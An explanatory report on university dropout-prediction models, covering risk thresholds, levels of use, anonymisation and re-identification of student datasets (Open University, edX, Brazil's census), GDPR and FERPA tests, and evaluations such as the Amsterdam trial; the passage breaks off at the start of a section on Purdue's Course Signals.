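# Predicting which university students will drop out: the rules for studying past records and for acting on individual students

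## How a dropout model works and the five ways its output can be used

Dropout prediction uses student records to estimate which students are likely to leave university without a degree. Universities keep most of these records for other reasons, such as charging fees and awarding degrees, and over the past decade or so researchers and software vendors have trained statistical models on them. An early-warning system consists of such a model and the procedures around it. It is meant to identify students who are likely to leave or fail while there is still time to act. *Early warning systems and indicators of dropping out of upper secondary school* (Bowers, 2021) describes the aim for schools as directing limited resources to the students most likely to drop out, and universities give much the same reason.

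The same dropout model can be used for very different purposes. A planning office might use it to learn why students left ten years ago, and a scholarship office might use it to decide which students lose their funding.

### The parts of an early-warning system

A dropout model is built from the records of past students whose outcome the university already knows. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, used twelve years of records from the University of California, Irvine, covering 33,133 students who entered between 2011 and 2016.

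Someone then has to define "dropout", and definitions differ. At Irvine the researchers counted a student as a dropout after four consecutive terms without a course and without a degree. That rule counts students who transfer and graduate elsewhere as dropouts, but not students who return after a year off (three terms). *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of 1,343 engineering students, instead counts anyone who leaves the programme without graduating, so a student who switches from engineering to economics is a leaver. Students still enrolled when the data end count as stayers, however slowly they are progressing. Some researchers also separate students whom the university dismissed from those who left by choice. A risk score predicts dropout as its makers defined it, so two universities' scores may not measure the same thing.

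Predictors are the facts about each student that the model may use. Irvine's model had 39. Some date from before entry, including age, ethnicity, parents' education, family income, school grades and distance from home. University grades, courses passed, changes of major and terms enrolled accumulate afterwards. Models can also use financial records. *Educational Data Mining for Dropout Prediction* (Colpo, Primo and colleagues, 2024), a review of 71 studies, describes an American model that uses financial-aid records and a Taiwanese one that uses loan applications and absences. Other predictors can come from online activity, mainly logins and clicks on the website where students find course materials. The Irvine researchers left out clicks because courses use such sites so differently, and surveys because too few students answer them.

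In training, a program searches the past records for combinations of predictors that separated leavers from stayers. Logistic regression, an old and simple method, gives each predictor a weight and adds up the results. A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees, each on a different sample of past students. Each tree sorts students through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their grade average is above a certain value, and the forest averages the trees' answers. Researchers hold back some students' records from training and test the model on them to check that it works on students beyond those it was trained on.

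The usual measure of a dropout model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen leaver a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. After students' first year at Irvine, the random forest reached 0.83 and logistic regression 0.82. The choice of method, which much of the research literature discusses, made little difference there.

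The finished model gives each student a risk score, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that the student will leave. If the scores are well calibrated, about 30% of the students who score 0.3 leave. The university sets a threshold and flags each student whose score passes it. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), which compares 14 models, gives 0.3 as an example of a threshold. An intervention is anything the university does to or for a student because of a score or flag, from a phone call to a loss of funding. People, not the training process, determine the threshold and the intervention.

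### How accuracy changes between enrolment and later semesters

A model has little data about a student on the first day. At enrolment, the Irvine model classified students no more accurately than a rule that predicts nobody will leave, although it ranked them somewhat better than chance. Its AUC reached 0.76 after one term, 0.83 after one year and 0.91 after two.

The most useful predictors also change as students progress. At enrolment, the Irvine model relied most on whether a student was still learning English (such students were less likely to leave), then on school grades, advanced-placement exam scores and ethnicity. By the end of the first term, university grades were by far the strongest predictor. The score therefore depends heavily on a student's background at first, but later mostly on what the student has done since arriving. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout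 Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* found a similar pattern within a single course module, where clicks in the first four weeks and the number of active weeks predicted dropout better than demographic background or earlier qualifications did.

Some of the later accuracy is less useful because the model is partly detecting departures that have already begun. Two years in, the strongest predictor at Irvine was the number of terms a student had enrolled. The definition of dropout requires four missed terms, so a student who has already been away for two or three still counts as someone who might leave. A call from an adviser may come too late for such a student. Glandorf and colleagues describe the choice universities face as a trade-off between acting early and waiting for better evidence.

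Overall accuracy, the share of students a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide to any of this. After the first year the Irvine model was right about 90.2% of students. Predicting that everyone stays would have been right about 86.9%, and would have found no leavers at all. Two other measures say more. Precision is the share of flagged students who really leave, and recall is the share of leavers who receive a flag. In *CAPIRE* (2025), another study of engineering students, precision rises from 68% in the first semester to 77% in the fourth, and recall from 73% to 82%. (The paper's overall accuracy figures are hard to credit. Its fourth-semester precision, recall and dropout rate together imply accuracy of about 91%, and its table gives 81%.)

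Reporting of this kind is patchy across the field. Setiawan, Noersasongko and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Multi-class Prediction of Student Drop-out and Graduation*, reviewed 70 studies and found that 33 did not report how they dealt with the rarity of dropout. Only two reported adjusting the threshold. Sixty-two used data private to an institution, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. García-García, Gómez-Núñez and Molla-Esparza (2026), in *Applications of learning analytics in the study of academic performance*, reviewed earlier reviews and found the performance measures too dissimilar to support firm conclusions. A vendor's or researcher's headline accuracy figure is therefore, on its own, very little evidence of how a model would perform at another university.

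### What a threshold does

Suppose a university has 10,000 students, of whom 1,500 will drop out and 8,500 will stay. With a high threshold, its model correctly flags 60% of the students who will drop out and wrongly flags 10% of those who will stay. Lowering the threshold raises these figures to 80% and 25%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers flagged (correct flags) | 900 | 1,200 |
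| Stayers flagged (wrong flags) | 850 | 2,125 |
| Leavers missed | 600 | 300 |
| Total flags | 1,750 | 3,325 |
| Precision | 51% | 36% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.5% | 75.8% |

Even with the higher threshold, almost half of the flagged students would have stayed anyway. Lowering the threshold identifies 300 more leavers but wrongly flags 1,275 more students, roughly four for each additional leaver. It also reduces overall accuracy below the 85% that the university would get by predicting that nobody leaves. The lower threshold may well be better despite this, depending on what happens to flagged students.

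Suppose each flagged student gets a phone call that takes an adviser twenty minutes. The 850 needless calls under the higher threshold would take about 283 hours of staff time, and the 2,125 under the lower one about 708. Those hours are a significant expense for an advising office, and Setiawan and colleagues rightly treat staff capacity as a limit on how many false alarms a university can handle. But a student who did not need the call loses only a few minutes. If calls help at all, many universities would accept the extra work to reach 300 more leavers.

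Now suppose that flagged students lose a grant. With the higher threshold, 850 students who would have graduated lose their funding. Some of them may leave because of it, and next year's training data will then record them as correct predictions. The 900 students who were correctly flagged don't benefit either, because losing a grant gives them no reason to stay.

Let *p* be a student's risk score, *B* the benefit of flagging someone who would otherwise leave, and *C* the loss from flagging someone who would have stayed. Flagging is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so the threshold for *p* is *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the benefit of reaching a leaver is nine times the loss from a needless call, the university should call everyone with a score above 0.1. If wrongly withdrawing funding does nine times as much harm as correctly withdrawing it does good, the threshold rises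 to 0.9, which few students will reach. A threshold of 0.3 is right when the loss from a wrong flag is a little under half the benefit of a correct one. The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated and that *B* is above zero, because a call that changes nothing has no benefit at any threshold.

Wrong flags can also be more common in some groups of students than in others. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* defines bias in these models as incorrect predictions at disproportionately higher rates for racially minoritised groups. At Irvine, the AUC was about the same for women and men, for richer and poorer students, and for students from underrepresented minorities and their peers. This is only partly reassuring, because AUC covers every possible threshold and a university uses just one. In the Irvine data, 18.9% of students from underrepresented minorities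 left, against about 13% of all students. A group with more leavers will tend to have higher scores, so its stayers are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Checking for this means counting wrong flags in each group at the threshold the university uses.

A project can also require bias testing before a model is used. Colpo and colleagues describe a national project for secondary schools in Uruguay that tested its eight dropout models for bias on three protected characteristics and approved seven.

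### The five levels of use

A university's use of a model's output falls into one of five levels, ordered from least to most by how much the use can affect an individual student.

1. Study of past records. Researchers analyse students whose outcomes the university already knows, and nobody uses the results to act on any student in the data. One American team found that computer science students tended to leave after taking introductory programming and mathematics, often more than once because they had failed. A department could redesign those courses for future students without ever looking up a name.

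2. Planning for groups. The university runs the model on current students but uses only totals. One of the systems in the review by Colpo and colleagues forecasts roughly how many students will leave in each period. A dean can use such a figure to decide how many tutors to hire.

3. Score shown to staff. An adviser or lecturer sees a named student's score or flag and decides what to do about it. At a public university in the south-eastern United States, researchers gave academic advisers a list of likely leavers to examine.

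4. Automatic message. The system contacts the student without anyone deciding to do so in that particular case. Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out a platform to about 46,000 students in autumn 2026, and Bay (2026), in *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success*, quotes its chancellor on the goal: "The grade goes in, the student gets notified", with tutoring available to book at once. In that example the trigger is a grade, but a risk score could do the same job.

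5. Automatic consequence. A flag changes what a student receives or may do, and nobody reviews the case first. The student might lose a grant or find enrolment blocked. The consequence can also be a benefit. One researcher simulated using dropout scores, alongside a measure of family income, to decide which Chilean school pupils should receive cash transfers. The costly mistake in that case is the missed leaver, who gets nothing.

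About 80% of the 71 studies that Colpo and colleagues examined stopped at the first level, testing their models only on historical data. Fourteen scored current students, eleven gave staff some kind of interface, and three of those eleven connected it to the institution's own databases. Most of the evidence on dropout models therefore concerns how well they predict, and there is much less on what happens to students once a university starts using the predictions. The review covers papers published up to 2022, and commercial products seldom appear in academic journals, so these figures are a better guide to research than to how many universities now run such systems.

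The same model can pass through all five levels without any change to its code. For example, an analyst might train a model on students who entered between 2015 and 2020 to learn which courses precede departures. The following autumn, the analyst runs it on current students and adds up their scores. If the scores are well calibrated, the sum is the number of students expected to leave, and the university can use it to plan for groups. A colleague in the advising office then asks for the names of the students with high scores. Later, someone writes a rule that emails every student whose score is above a threshold, and the finance office eventually ties grant renewal to the same threshold.

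The levels differed in whose records went into the model, who received its output and what the recipient did with it. Someone who reviewed only the code, or only the accuracy figures, could not tell which level the university had reached. Decisions made at an earlier level also carry over unnoticed. A threshold that flags a quarter of all students who stay may be sensible for phone calls, but if the finance office adopts it unchanged, 2,125 students in the worked example lose money by mistake. Glandorf and colleagues warn of a similar misuse, in which a retention model is used for admission decisions.

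A university can move from the third level to the fifth without adopting a new rule. Meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer with the information, time and authority to reach a different result from the model's. An officer is involved in name only if they have two minutes for each file, see only the flag and are expected to confirm it. Each data-protection law has its own test for whether a decision made this way counts as automated. Showing scores to staff is also risky, even when nobody intends a penalty, because lecturers may treat a flagged student differently. The Irvine researchers suggest sending warnings straight to students or to a central advising office instead.

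### Personal data, profiling and anonymity

In data-protection law, personal data means information about an identifiable person. A student's grades, login records and risk score are all personal data. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for them. For student records, this is normally the university, even when an outside company runs the software. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A university that calculates a risk score for a named student is therefore profiling that student, even if nobody looks at the score.

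Pseudonymised and anonymised records are easy to confuse. In pseudonymised records, a code replaces each name, and someone with further information can link the code back to the person. For instance, the registry might replace a student's name with a number and keep the list that connects the two. Nobody can identify a person from anonymised records by any means reasonably likely to be used. A table showing that 212 of last year's 1,400 first-year students left would usually count as anonymised.

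The distinction affects the levels of use. Researchers can often study past cohorts with anonymised records, and a planning office needs only totals in its final report. But to show a score to staff, send a message or impose a consequence, the university has to know whose score it is, so it needs names or codes that it can turn back into names. Colpo and colleagues see this as a main reason why so much research stops at historical data, since privacy concerns often leave researchers with anonymous, partial extracts and no continuing access to the university's databases.

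Data described as "anonymous" in a research paper may only have had the names removed, but the legal tests are stricter. A row that gives age, sex, home town, degree programme and year of entry can identify one person. If only one 43-year-old woman from a small town started physics in 2019, former classmates who see the data will know which grades are hers.

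## When student records are anonymous: the Open University, edX and Brazilian census releases

A university can share or publish its old student records without most of the duties that apply to personal data if the records are anonymous, but removing the names is rarely enough to make them anonymous.

The Open University in Britain published a dataset of student records in 2017 and still offers it. Harvard and MIT published the records of online learners in 2014, then replaced them with a heavily redacted version after a researcher reported that he had identified one of the learners. In 2022, Brazil's national education statistics institute took down detailed files that researchers had used for years.

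### How k-anonymity works

Publishers often rely on k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. Quasi-identifiers are facts, such as age or postcode, that do not name a student but that an outsider might learn elsewhere. A dataset is k-anonymous if every row has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 other rows. To meet this condition, the publisher makes values coarser (an exact age becomes an age band) or deletes rows that still match too few others.

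Here are six invented students. The publisher keeps the true ages and postcodes back and releases the other columns.

| Row | True age | True postcode | Published age | Published postcode | Courses | Failed a course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 40211 | 18–24 | 402xx | Biology, Statistics | No |
| 2 | 21 | 40213 | 18–24 | 402xx | Biology, Statistics | Yes |
| 3 | 22 | 40218 | 18–24 | 402xx | Biology, Latin | Yes |
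| 4 | 34 | 40532 | 30–39 | 405xx | Biology, Latin | Yes |
| 5 | 37 | 40535 | 30–39 | 405xx | History, Latin | Yes |
| 6 | 38 | 40539 | 30–39 | 405xx | History, Latin | Yes |

Each published row shares its age band and postcode area with two others, so the release is 3-anonymous with respect to age and postcode. But a neighbour who knows that Maria is 22, lives in 40218 and takes Biology and Latin can still identify her row. Her age and postcode match rows 1, 2 and 3, and her courses match rows 3 and 4. Row 3 must therefore be hers, and it shows the neighbour that she failed a course.

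The publisher could treat courses as a quasi-identifier too, and replace them with the number of courses taken. That would protect Maria, but researchers could no longer study which courses students fail. It also would not protect the older group, because all three of its members failed at least one course. Anyone who knows a 37-year-old in that postcode area would learn that he failed a course without working out which row is his.

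### The Open University dataset

The Open University teaches mostly at a distance, and its course website records what students do on it. Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017) describe in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* how they prepared records from 22 runs of seven modules in 2013 and 2014. The files contain students' backgrounds, assessment results and about 10.7 million entries of daily click totals.

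The team deleted social security numbers, dates of birth and the university's student numbers, and gave each student a new random number. They replaced module names with the codes AAA to GGG, and calendar dates with the number of days from the start of the module, so an assignment submitted on 24 October might be recorded as submitted on day 19.

They then chose six quasi-identifiers: gender, age, region, disability, highest earlier qualification and the deprivation level of the student's neighbourhood. They set *k* to 5 and allowed the anonymisation software, ARX, to delete up to 20% of records. Their settings favoured deleting unusual students' records over coarsening everyone's data. ARX deleted about 15% of the records, reducing the total from 38,239 to 32,593, and coarsened age and deprivation level.

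Kuzilek and colleagues conclude that nobody can use the dataset to link records to individual students, and the Open University still presents it as anonymised. The method does not support a claim that strong. It guarantees five matching rows only for the six facts on the list, not for assessment scores, submission days, registration dates or daily clicks. A former student who remembered when a friend handed in two or three assignments might well find the friend's row, because the files include the module's assessment schedule, which anyone who took the module would recognise.

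Students are especially easy to identify from activity logs. In *The Third-Party Access Effect*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) examined one semester of e-book logs from 752 Japanese secondary-school pupils, with codes in place of names. Four known moments of activity, each accurate to the minute, were enough to single out 91.3% of the pupils. An outsider might learn these times from social media posts about studying.

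When the researchers coarsened the times to dates, almost nobody in that dataset could be singled out, even by someone who knew eight dates. Several students could still be singled out in a university module with only 51 people, who did not all open the material on the same days. Ito and colleagues did not test the Open University's files. Their results suggest that publishing daily totals removed much of the risk there, although those totals also record which page a student opened and how often they clicked. Even when a record matches only one person, an outsider can't put a name to it without knowing that the person is in the data and having the right dates.

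### Learners identified in the edX data

Harvard and MIT founded edX in 2012 to offer online courses open to anyone. In May 2014 they released learners' records from 16 of its first courses, after what Harvard called "a careful process of de-identification". The team replaced usernames with random codes, removed internet addresses, reduced locations to countries or continents, and set *k* to 5. According to US Department of Education guidance, statisticians regard groups of three as the absolute minimum, so groups of five were cautious by that standard.

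Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, found the weakness in how the team had grouped the quasi-identifiers. The team had checked each course separately, using gender, year of birth, country, enrolment in that course and number of forum posts there, and had also checked the combination of courses each learner took. But it never checked all of these facts together. When Cohen did, 33,925 learners (7.1% of those in the release) were unique.

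Even the check on course combinations had failed, since 245 learners had a combination that no one else in the dataset shared. Cohen suspects that the team first made the combinations 5-anonymous and then deleted more rows to fix the other groups, which removed some learners' matches.

Counting unique rows overstates the danger here, because many learners had not given their gender or year of birth. Someone looking for an Italian woman born in 1986 could not rule out rows with those fields blank. Cohen still found 9,125 learners who would be unique whatever the missing values were.

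An outsider would not need to know all the quasi-identifiers either. People list course certificates on their CVs, and an employer would usually also know an applicant's rough age, location and education. Of the 16,224 learners who had earned a certificate, 732 were unique on that information even after allowing for blanks. Of those 732, 333 had failed at least one other course, which an employer could have learned from the dataset even if the CV left it out.

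Cohen then tried this by buying a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting search for $119.95 and looking by hand for 135 learners who were easy to tell apart. He found three, each of whom had registered for an edX course and not completed it. He estimates a 90–95% chance that the matches are right, but could not confirm them because his university's ethics board told him not to contact the people.

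Three out of 135 is a low success rate, and it depended on who had a LinkedIn profile that Cohen could open. Cohen searched by hand, alone and with little effort, so the rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the risk. Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the dataset after Cohen reported the problem, but they could not recall the old copies. People had downloaded the file more than 650 times in its first month.

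Cohen's paper also examines k-anonymity itself. Suppose two rows match, and the software has blanked the disability field in both. If the software blanks a field only when it must, the two students must differ, so one is disabled and the other is not. Cohen proves that attackers can sometimes use such clues to recover much of the hidden data, even when every column counts as a quasi-identifier. The proof applies to software that never hides more than necessary. As far as Cohen knows, none of the common packages, including ARX, guarantees this, and he did not test the attack on them. The proof is a reason to distrust k-anonymity as a general guarantee, but not evidence that anyone can recover hidden data from the Open University's files this way.

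The protection failed, and it also made the data less useful for research. The edX team removed 121,160 of 597,692 learners, about a fifth. The most active learners were the most likely to be removed, because forum posts counted as a quasi-identifier. The share of course registrations that ended in a certificate was 5.1% in the original data but under 3% in the public file, so anyone who used the public file to study completion would have started with a rate that was far too low.

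Ito and colleagues ran simple regressions on four sets of learning logs and calculated how many students would have to opt out, in the worst case, to change a result. For many of the estimates, losing fewer than 10% of students was enough to reverse the direction of an effect or its statistical significance. Real losses are rarely the worst case, but deleting unusual students doesn't remove students at random.

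### The legal tests in the European Union and the United States

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", such as singling them out, given the cost, time and technology available. This test appears in Recital 26, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the rules, and British law has kept it. The regulation does not apply to anonymous information, but coded records that someone could link to a person with additional information remain personal data.

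This test is less demanding than a mathematical guarantee because far-fetched attacks do not count, but a search that costs $119.95 is not far-fetched. The result can also change over time, because data that nobody could realistically identify in 2014 may be easy to identify once more people post their certificates online.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on coded records on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Some shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them that Deloitte would receive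 their comments.

The Court held that whether pseudonymised data are personal depends on who holds them. They remain personal for an organisation that holds the key. For a recipient, they are personal only if that recipient could realistically identify someone, including by comparing the data with other sources. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises at collection and depends on whether the collecting organisation can identify them, so Deloitte's lack of a key did not exempt the SRB. The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

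When a university sends coded student records to an outside research group and keeps the key, the records are still personal data for the university, which must tell students about the recipients. They may not be personal data for the research group, but withholding the key does not guarantee this. If the file contains full course histories and birth years, the group might identify students from LinkedIn, as Cohen did, and the records would then be personal data for the group too.

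In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, which they thought went well beyond the Court's ruling. Unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, universities should work from the existing definition as the Court interprets it.

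In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs education records at institutions that receive federal education funding. An institution may release records without consent once it has removed all personally identifiable information and reasonably determined that the release does not identify a student, taking account of its other releases and other reasonably available information. Under the regulations, records are still identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community who lacks "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances" could identify a student with reasonable certainty.

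The US test therefore disregards a friend who can recognise a student's row only because of a private conversation, but Recital 26 has no such exception. FERPA also lets an institution attach a code to each de-identified record for education research, so that researchers can match later records from the same source. The institution must not base the code on personal information or reveal how it assigns codes. In Europe, a university that kept the key to such codes would still hold personal data.

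The edX team designed its release to comply with FERPA, and lawyers for Harvard and MIT oversaw the work. Cohen argues that his identification of learners in the data undermines the claim of compliance, which seems right for the learners he identified. He had no personal knowledge of them, used information that anyone could buy, and was about 90–95% confident in the matches. UChicago News quotes him as saying that de-identification methods "should not free you of your obligations" to protect the data.

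### Brazil's education census files

INEP, the Brazilian government's education statistics institute, used to publish files from its school and higher-education censuses with one row for each student but no names. It commissioned researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais to test whether an outsider could still identify people. They found that someone who knew students' day and year of birth and the code of their degree course could re-identify 38.87% of students in the 2018 higher-education census, according to *Nota Técnica nº 1136/2022/CGAT/DTC/STPC* (2022), an analysis by CGU, Brazil's federal comptroller.

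In February 2022 INEP removed its historical files and began publishing much less detailed ones, citing Brazil's general data law. The compressed file for the 2021 school census was 23 megabytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for the year before, according to the data firm Lagom Data (Brasil de Fato, 2022).

Thirty-three organisations objected that the cut would greatly harm educational research and public scrutiny of schools. They also made a legal argument, which the national data-protection authority sets out in its analysis of the case (ANPD, 2022). The data law allows public bodies to process personal data without consent to meet a legal duty or carry out public policy, and INEP has a legal duty to run the censuses. The organisations added that any re-identification would probably be isolated, and that INEP had not published the studies it relied on.

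The claim about isolated cases looks weak because 38.87% of students were exposed to anyone who already knew their birth date and course. Many people know those facts about a classmate or colleague, though the figure does not count students who were actually identified. ANPD also observed that, in the old format, an attacker did not need any other open dataset.

The legal argument is stronger. Under Brazilian law, data are not anonymous if someone could reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort, judged by cost, time and available technology. CGU expected Brazil to follow the strict European reading, under which one identifiable person would be enough to make the whole file personal data. INEP found that its files were not anonymous, but that finding did not by itself require it to withhold them. CGU noted that Brazil's access-to-information law makes publication the rule and permits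 the release of personal data when the public interest outweighs privacy. ANPD also accepted that a public body may lawfully publish data with some remaining risk, if it first assesses the risk to the people concerned and takes proportionate precautions.

Critics also thought INEP could have changed the files less. Iede, a Brazilian education research institute, argued in *Análise empírica sobre a supressão dos microdados do Censo Escolar* (2022) that adjusting some variables could reduce the risk of re-identification drastically or even to zero. That may be true for a particular list of quasi-identifiers, but the edX release shows that relying on such lists is risky. Tailoring extracts to each request is also risky, because someone could combine the extracts to rebuild the original file.

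INEP's alternative was a secure room where approved researchers could work with the protected data. Under rules set out in May 2022 (Inep, 2022), each project could have one lead researcher and up to two assistants, and nobody could take part in more than two projects at once. This protects students much better than an open download and still lets researchers use detailed records. But it is slow, and useless to a journalist or a local education office that wants to check a figure quickly.

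CNPGC and ANTC (2023), which represent prosecutors and auditors attached to Brazil's audit courts, criticised how INEP had applied the data law, without questioning the law's importance. In October 2023 ANPEd, the national association for education research, asked INEP in a motion (*Moção nº 08*, 2023) to restore all the files for open download, including the higher-education census.

### Two studies of past records

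Studies of past students can still be useful when researchers have detailed records. *A model for predicting student nurse attrition during pre-registration training* (Crisp, Cook and Jones, 2025) used the University of Staffordshire's own administrative data on 1,840 nursing students who enrolled between 2013 and 2019. The records covered students' backgrounds, module results and any interruption of their studies. The researchers fitted separate logistic regressions for different stages of the degree.

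| Outcome predicted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Leaving in the first year, from data at enrolment | 0.60 |
| Leaving in the first year, for students still there after six months, with early results | 0.76 |
| Leaving in the second year | 0.83 |
| Failing to complete, for students still there after two years | 0.90 |

As at Irvine, university results predicted dropout much better than students' backgrounds, which predicted little. Students who took a break in their first year also had 3.7 times the odds of leaving in the second. Crisp and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.76 has another explanation. An unusual number of students left three to five months after enrolling, and the model with early results excludes them. It may do better partly because it leaves out the cases that are hardest to predict.

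The figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers split the data into training and validation sets many times and kept the split with the highest AUC among those where the two sets agreed. Even with a high AUC, many flags can be wrong. At the paper's example threshold, the last model catches 83% of students who fail to complete and wrongly flags 18% of the rest. Because only 6.4% of students at that stage fail to complete, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

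Crisp and colleagues write that a support lecturer now works with the groups and individuals at risk. The university has therefore gone beyond studying past records to showing staff who might leave. The study cannot show whether the lecturer's work reduces departures, because it does not compare students who received this support with similar students who did not. Its associations are also not enough to determine what the university should change. For example, students who interrupt their studies may leave because of the illness or money trouble that caused the break, in which case forbidding breaks would make things worse.

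da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, approached the question of intervention through simulation. They used the Open University dataset, whose 32,593 records turn out to be module registrations by 28,785 different people. The outcome is withdrawal from a module, which is not the same as leaving the university.

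Da Silva and colleagues' model estimates each student's chance of withdrawing in each week. Its AUC is 0.84 across all the weekly records, but most of those are for uneventful weeks. For ranking registrations by whether the student will withdraw by week 18, the AUC is 0.77, against 0.66 for the best model without weekly activity. The researchers rightly tell readers to rely on the 0.77. Average risk was highest in the first four weeks, which is useful for planning support.

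They then simulated a rule that flags a student after a week without activity on the course website and reduces the predicted risk for two weeks. If *h* is the chance of withdrawing in a given week, the chance of remaining to week *t* is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₜ).

A student with a 2% risk of dropping out in each of two weeks has a 96.0% chance of remaining after both. If we assume that a message cuts the weekly risk by a fifth, to 1.6%, the chance rises to 96.8%, but this gain comes entirely from the assumption. In the paper by Da Silva and colleagues, an assumed cut of 8% keeps about 106 more of 9,778 registrations going to week 18, an increase of 1.1 percentage points. An assumed cut of 60% raises the increase to 8.7 points. They state that these figures are not estimates of what a real message would do.

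Another version of the simulation instead adds a login after the message to the student's recorded activity, then recalculates the risk with the model. This gives an increase of 1.2 points. This version looks more realistic but makes its own assumption, that a login prompted by a message is as good a sign as an unprompted one. Students who log in unprompted may simply be more motivated, in which case a message could get a student to log in without changing their decision to leave.

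The term "intervention-free" also needs care. The dataset doesn't record who received help, but Open University students have tutors, and some probably got help when they fell behind. A student whom a tutor persuaded to stay is recorded simply as having stayed. The model therefore estimates the risk of dropping out under the support that already existed, and nobody can separate the effect of that support from the underlying risk afterwards. To estimate the effect of a new intervention, a university needs to know who received it and what happened to comparable students who did not. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make that comparison.

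### Why live use needs identifiable data

Anonymised records are enough to train a model, because training requires only that the predictors and outcome in each row belong to the same person. But advisers need to know which students have high scores before they can call them, so the records used to score those students cannot be anonymous to the university.

If the university replaced names with codes, an outside company could score the records and return the results without learning who the students were. After *EDPS v SRB*, the company might be able to argue that it held no personal data. But the university would have to turn the codes back into names before anyone could contact a student. For the university, the records and scores are personal data throughout.

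A model trained on anonymised records may also be less accurate for current students than its published results suggest. The Open University's software deleted the records of students with unusual combinations of characteristics, but a live system will have to make predictions about such students every term. The university would have to test the model on its own past students before relying on it, and their records would normally be personal data.

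Ismayilzada, Karimov and Saarela (2025) note in *Mining for Knowledge, Not Trouble* that anonymisation prevents institutions from linking a student's records over time. Pseudonymisation keeps that link, which leaves some risk of re-identification. A university needs the link to find out whether the students it called in October were still enrolled in June.

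## Whether showing advisers a risk score helps: the Amsterdam trial and other evaluations

A university that shows advisers risk scores expects fewer students to leave. For this, the model must identify likely leavers, and the help they receive must keep some of them enrolled. The score must also direct that help better than a simpler rule, such as calling everyone who failed a course, or the university could get the same benefit without a model. Researchers have run few trials of such help and have rarely compared a score with a simpler rule.

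### The Amsterdam trial

The most direct test of showing scores to staff is a randomised field experiment at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reported in *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2021). The system gave student counsellors risk information about individual students. The experiment compared first-year dropout and academic performance under counselling that used this information and counselling that did not.

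The system predicted accurately which students were at risk. But giving its predictions to counsellors did not reduce dropout or improve students' performance.

The trial used ordinary counselling as the comparison, so it measured what the risk information added, not whether counselling helps. Even an accurate score could add nothing if counsellors already know who is struggling or have no time to call more students. Counsellors may also have little to offer the students they call, because a score gives the chance that a student will leave but not the reason. Plak and colleagues lean towards this last explanation and suggest that counsellors might need more actionable feedback and recommended ways of counselling. Their suggestion is plausible but needs to be tested in a separate trial.

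Failing to find an effect also doesn't by itself show that there is none. The paper's abstract reports the result without a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, so readers can't tell from the abstract which effects the trial rules out.

A null result from one university can rule out a large benefit, but seldom a modest one. Suppose a trial has 1,000 students in each group and 20% of both groups drop out. The measured effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 percentage points fewer dropouts to 3.5 points more. The true effect could be a fall from 20% to 16.5%, which would keep 35 more students in every 1,000 and might easily pay for the system. To narrow the interval to one point either way, the trial would need about 12,300 students in each group, more than most universities admit in a year.

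The Amsterdam result still counts against treating accuracy as evidence of benefit, because the model predicted well and the counselling went no better. The threshold formula in the first section depends on *B*, the benefit of flagging a student who would otherwise leave, which AUC does not measure.

The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, an online university, has built a system whose output is closer to the feedback that Plak and colleagues recommend. *A Predictive Analytics Infrastructure to Support a Trustworthy Early Warning System* describes the system, which takes each grade a student could get on the next assignment and predicts whether the student would then fail the course. In one example, the model predicts failure for every grade up to C+ and a pass for B or A, so the student can aim for at least a B. Students can see their own warning level and recommendations, and instructors can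 see the levels for their class.

Such a goal is easier to act on than a percentage, but it relies on a correlation. Past students who got a B may have passed the course because they understood the material, and a student who crams for a B may not do as well. The paper assesses the system against seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and transparency. A system could meet all seven without helping anyone pass, so a trial would be needed to find out whether the goals help.

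### How Purdue overstated the effect of Course Signals

Without a fair comparison, a university can easily credit an early-warning system with keeping students who would have stayed anyway. Purdue University in Indiana made this mistake with Course Signals, one of the best-known of these systems. The software gave each student in a course a red, yellow or green light based on grades, effort and background, and instructors used the lights to decide whom to contact.

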